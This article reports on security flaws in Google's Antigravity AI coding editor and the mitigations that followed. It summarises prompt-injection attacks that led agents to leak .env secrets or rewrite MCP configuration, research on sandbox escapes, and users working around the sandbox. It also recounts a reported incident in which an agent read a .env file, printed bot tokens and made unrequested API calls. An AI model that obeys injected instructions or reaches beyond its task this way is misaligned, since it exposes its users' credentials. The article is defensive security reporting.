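This defence works better for researchers than for users. Google put the list on its website for bug hunters, in a section on invalid reports, where few developers would look before installing an editor. A warning also did little against Mindgard's attack, which no setting had stopped.

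Google's labels were confusing too. It had told P1njc70r, the researcher who reported the image leak before Rehberger published it, that the leak was intended behaviour. Yet according to Rehberger's post, Google had also announced on the known issues page that its team was working on fixes. To an outsider, "intended behaviour" reads as a decision to leave the flaw in place, though it may just have been the closest label available for a report that Google did not want to reward.

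### Secure Mode and the terminal sandbox

On 8 December 2025, Google added Secure Mode, an optional setting that requires human review of the agent's actions, and renamed it strict mode in February 2026. Requiring approval before each edit should have exposed Mindgard's attack, because a user who had typed "hi" would have seen a request to change a configuration file. Mindgard has not published a test showing whether it did.

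Pillar Security reported a flaw on 6 January 2026 that let an attacker run code even in the new Secure Mode. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop.

Between January and March 2026, Google also introduced a sandbox for the agent's terminal commands, first on macOS and then on Linux. A sandbox makes the operating system refuse access to certain files or connections, whatever commands the model issues. This is more reliable than the protections that failed in November. The sandbox also blocked access to files listed in .gitignore, which closed the terminal route that PromptArmor's agent had used.

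Google left the sandbox off by default, according to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, who turned it on, then off again because it repeatedly prompted for a command to repair a folder's ownership. In the forum thread *[BUG] Windows*, non-Mac users reported that their terminal commands had stopped working because Antigravity was trying to start a sandbox program that exists only on Macs. One reply recommended updating Antigravity, and a user later traced the problem to strict mode being on.

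After the sandbox blocked their installed packages, UglyBagOfMostlyWater suggested disabling the entries in .gitignore between commits. That would get the packages working, but if .gitignore also listed .env, the agent would regain access to the passwords. Users have an incentive to turn off or work around a safeguard that stops their programs from running.

CovertSwarm reported in early 2026 that it had stolen data through Antigravity, so the December release had not ended this kind of attack. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) described further security problems in Antigravity on 26 February. In July, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered Pillar's research on escaping the sandboxes that several coding agents use.

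### Permissions and defaults in late 2026

Antigravity had changed considerably by then. In May 2026 Google released Antigravity 2.0, a separate application for managing agents, and kept the original editor as the Antigravity IDE. It also released a command-line version.

Several updates restricted what agents could do without asking. A reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* explains that version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, marked folders such as .vscode and .cache as sensitive. In strict mode, the agent must ask before it opens these folders.

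According to the release notes *google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9*, the command-line version began to require exact matches for PowerShell scripts and complex commands, a stricter test than the editor had used at launch. Google also added the .git folder, which holds a project's version history, to the sandbox's list of dangerous locations.

Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which summarises Google's announcements, lists a permissions picker added beside the message box on 12 October. On 9 November, Google added an approval step before the browser agent downloads a file. That step would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, which only required the browser to open a web address. The permission prompt that now appears before the browser subagent starts is more relevant, but a user who has asked for help with a web page may well accept it.

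For companies, Google publishes both its default settings and its advice in Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. They differ in several places:

| Setting | Default | Google's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the agent's working folders | Deny | Keep at Deny |
| Terminal commands | Always proceed | Require review, or proceed in a sandbox |
| Sandbox mode | Off | On for work with untrusted code, dependencies or web content |
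| Web addresses open to the browser agent | No restriction | Limit to a list |

"Always proceed" runs terminal commands without asking. It is more permissive than Auto, the launch default that Rehberger criticised, which let the model decide whether to ask. Commands that run outside a sandbox might still reach outside files, much as PromptArmor's agent reached .env, although the refusal of such files looks like a stronger protection. Google warns on the same page that models can follow instructions hidden in files and web pages, so it evidently knows the risks of these defaults.

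A control directly relevant to Mindgard's attack lets a company's administrator specify the command that starts each MCP server, overriding the command in the user's own configuration file. According to Google Cloud, MCP servers are disabled by default and the list of approved commands is not configured. These settings apply to the newer application, the command-line version and extensions for other editors. Google does not list the original Antigravity IDE among the products it supports for companies.

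Individual users set permissions for each project instead. Google's tutorial for Antigravity 2.0 describes a security preset that can require review of terminal commands and file access, and lists of permitted file locations and web addresses. Users can also choose which MCP tools are available in each project, so an agent working on one project need not have access to tools set up for another.

### Whether Google fixed Mindgard's flaw

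No public record clearly shows that the flaw was fixed. Mindgard's vulnerability record lists dates for the discovery, report and publication, but not for a patch. The AVID entry includes Google's issue number but does not mention a fix. Releasebot's summaries for October and November 2026 often give only the number of fixes in a release, such as 18 on 9 November, and none mentions this flaw.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, said in notes written with AI help that Google had patched the flaw by 28 February 2026. CyberScoop gives that date for the patch to a different flaw, which Pillar reported in January. The Alliance probably confused the two flaws.

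Google has moved the MCP configuration file to a different folder in the user's home directory, according to its tutorial. Mindgard's original rule named the old location, so it might fail on a current version because it would write to the wrong place, but an attacker could easily correct the path. Whether the corrected attack would work depends on whether the agent can still write to the new location without permission and whether Antigravity still runs the commands in the file at launch. The tutorial doesn't cover either point.

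Google may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, since the product team had a bug report and companies don't always describe security fixes in their release notes. Strict mode and the newer file permissions may also block the attack for people who use them. But developers would have to test the default settings to know whether they are now safe against it.

### How the press and developers reacted

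Forbes ran the story under the headline "Google's Hot New AI Coding Tool Was Hacked A Day After Launch", referring to Mindgard's attack on its own installation. CybersecAsia, drawing on Forbes, described the flaw as critical, while Google initially thought it did not deserve a reward. They may have disagreed partly because they gave different weight to the need for a victim to open and trust a malicious project.

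The InfoWorld article pointed out that strong identity controls may not protect companies, because Antigravity acts under the identity of the person using it, so a command from an attacker looks like one from an authorised employee. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* focused on PromptArmor's findings and the default settings that let agents run commands automatically. TechTalks stressed that the attack exploited the same autonomy that Google was promoting as Antigravity's main strength.

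On Hacker News, one commenter wrote that the problem affected every coding agent with command-line access, not just Gemini or Antigravity. Another replied that Google still deserved some blame for encouraging users to let commands run automatically. Both points are valid, since other companies' agents had similar weaknesses, but Google chose its own defaults and put webhook.site on the allowlist.

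Google's admission that there was "no enforcement" around sensitive files annoyed several people. One commenter, who had written a simple coding agent, asked why Google had not limited Antigravity to a few tools for reading, searching and changing files, none of which could access secret files. That would block the terminal route PromptArmor's agent took, but it would also prevent Antigravity from running the code it writes.

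Others preferred a sandbox to more approval prompts. One commenter called agents "basically useless" if they had to ask about everything, and suggested isolating them completely and supplying software packages only from a controlled source. Commenters were more sceptical of lists of trusted websites. Strangers can post text on GitHub, Wikipedia and many other sites, so an attacker can plant an injection on a site that most users would approve.

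Willison recommended agents that run on a provider's servers as the easiest form of isolation, since a leak can then expose only the code and credentials the user has supplied. Willison also advised giving agents only test credentials with low spending limits. Neither measure depends on the model detecting an attack, and developers can adopt both without waiting for Google.

Rehberger advised developers to consider other editors until Google fixed the flaws, naming Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex among the more mature alternatives. He argued that these products had a better record of security and patching. Mindgard later reported project-file attacks on Codex and Cursor too, so switching would not have removed the risk.

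Some of the critics had a commercial interest in publicity about AI risks. Mindgard credited its own technology with helping to find the flaw, and PromptArmor ended its post with an advertisement for its monitoring service. Magid and Kupchik work for Lumia Security, which also sells monitoring. These interests are a reason to be careful with the firms' judgements of severity. They matter less for the demonstrations, because Google questioned in its replies whether the flaws were new and how serious they were, but did not deny that the attacks worked. Willison and Rehberger, who had no comparable product to sell, reached similar conclusions about the default settings.

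None of these reports describes a real attacker using the flaws found by Mindgard or PromptArmor. SecurityWeek's *Google Antigravity in Crosshairs of Security Researchers, Cybercriminals* does report that criminals used Antigravity's reputation to spread malware through fake downloads, which would put people at risk even if the real editor had no flaws.

In August 2026, a user reported on Google's forum that an agent had gone far beyond its task by reading a .env file, printing the access tokens for Telegram bots and using them to make real requests. The post, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, mentions no attacker. It is one user's account, but it resembles PromptArmor's demonstration in that the agent could read and use secrets that the task did not require.
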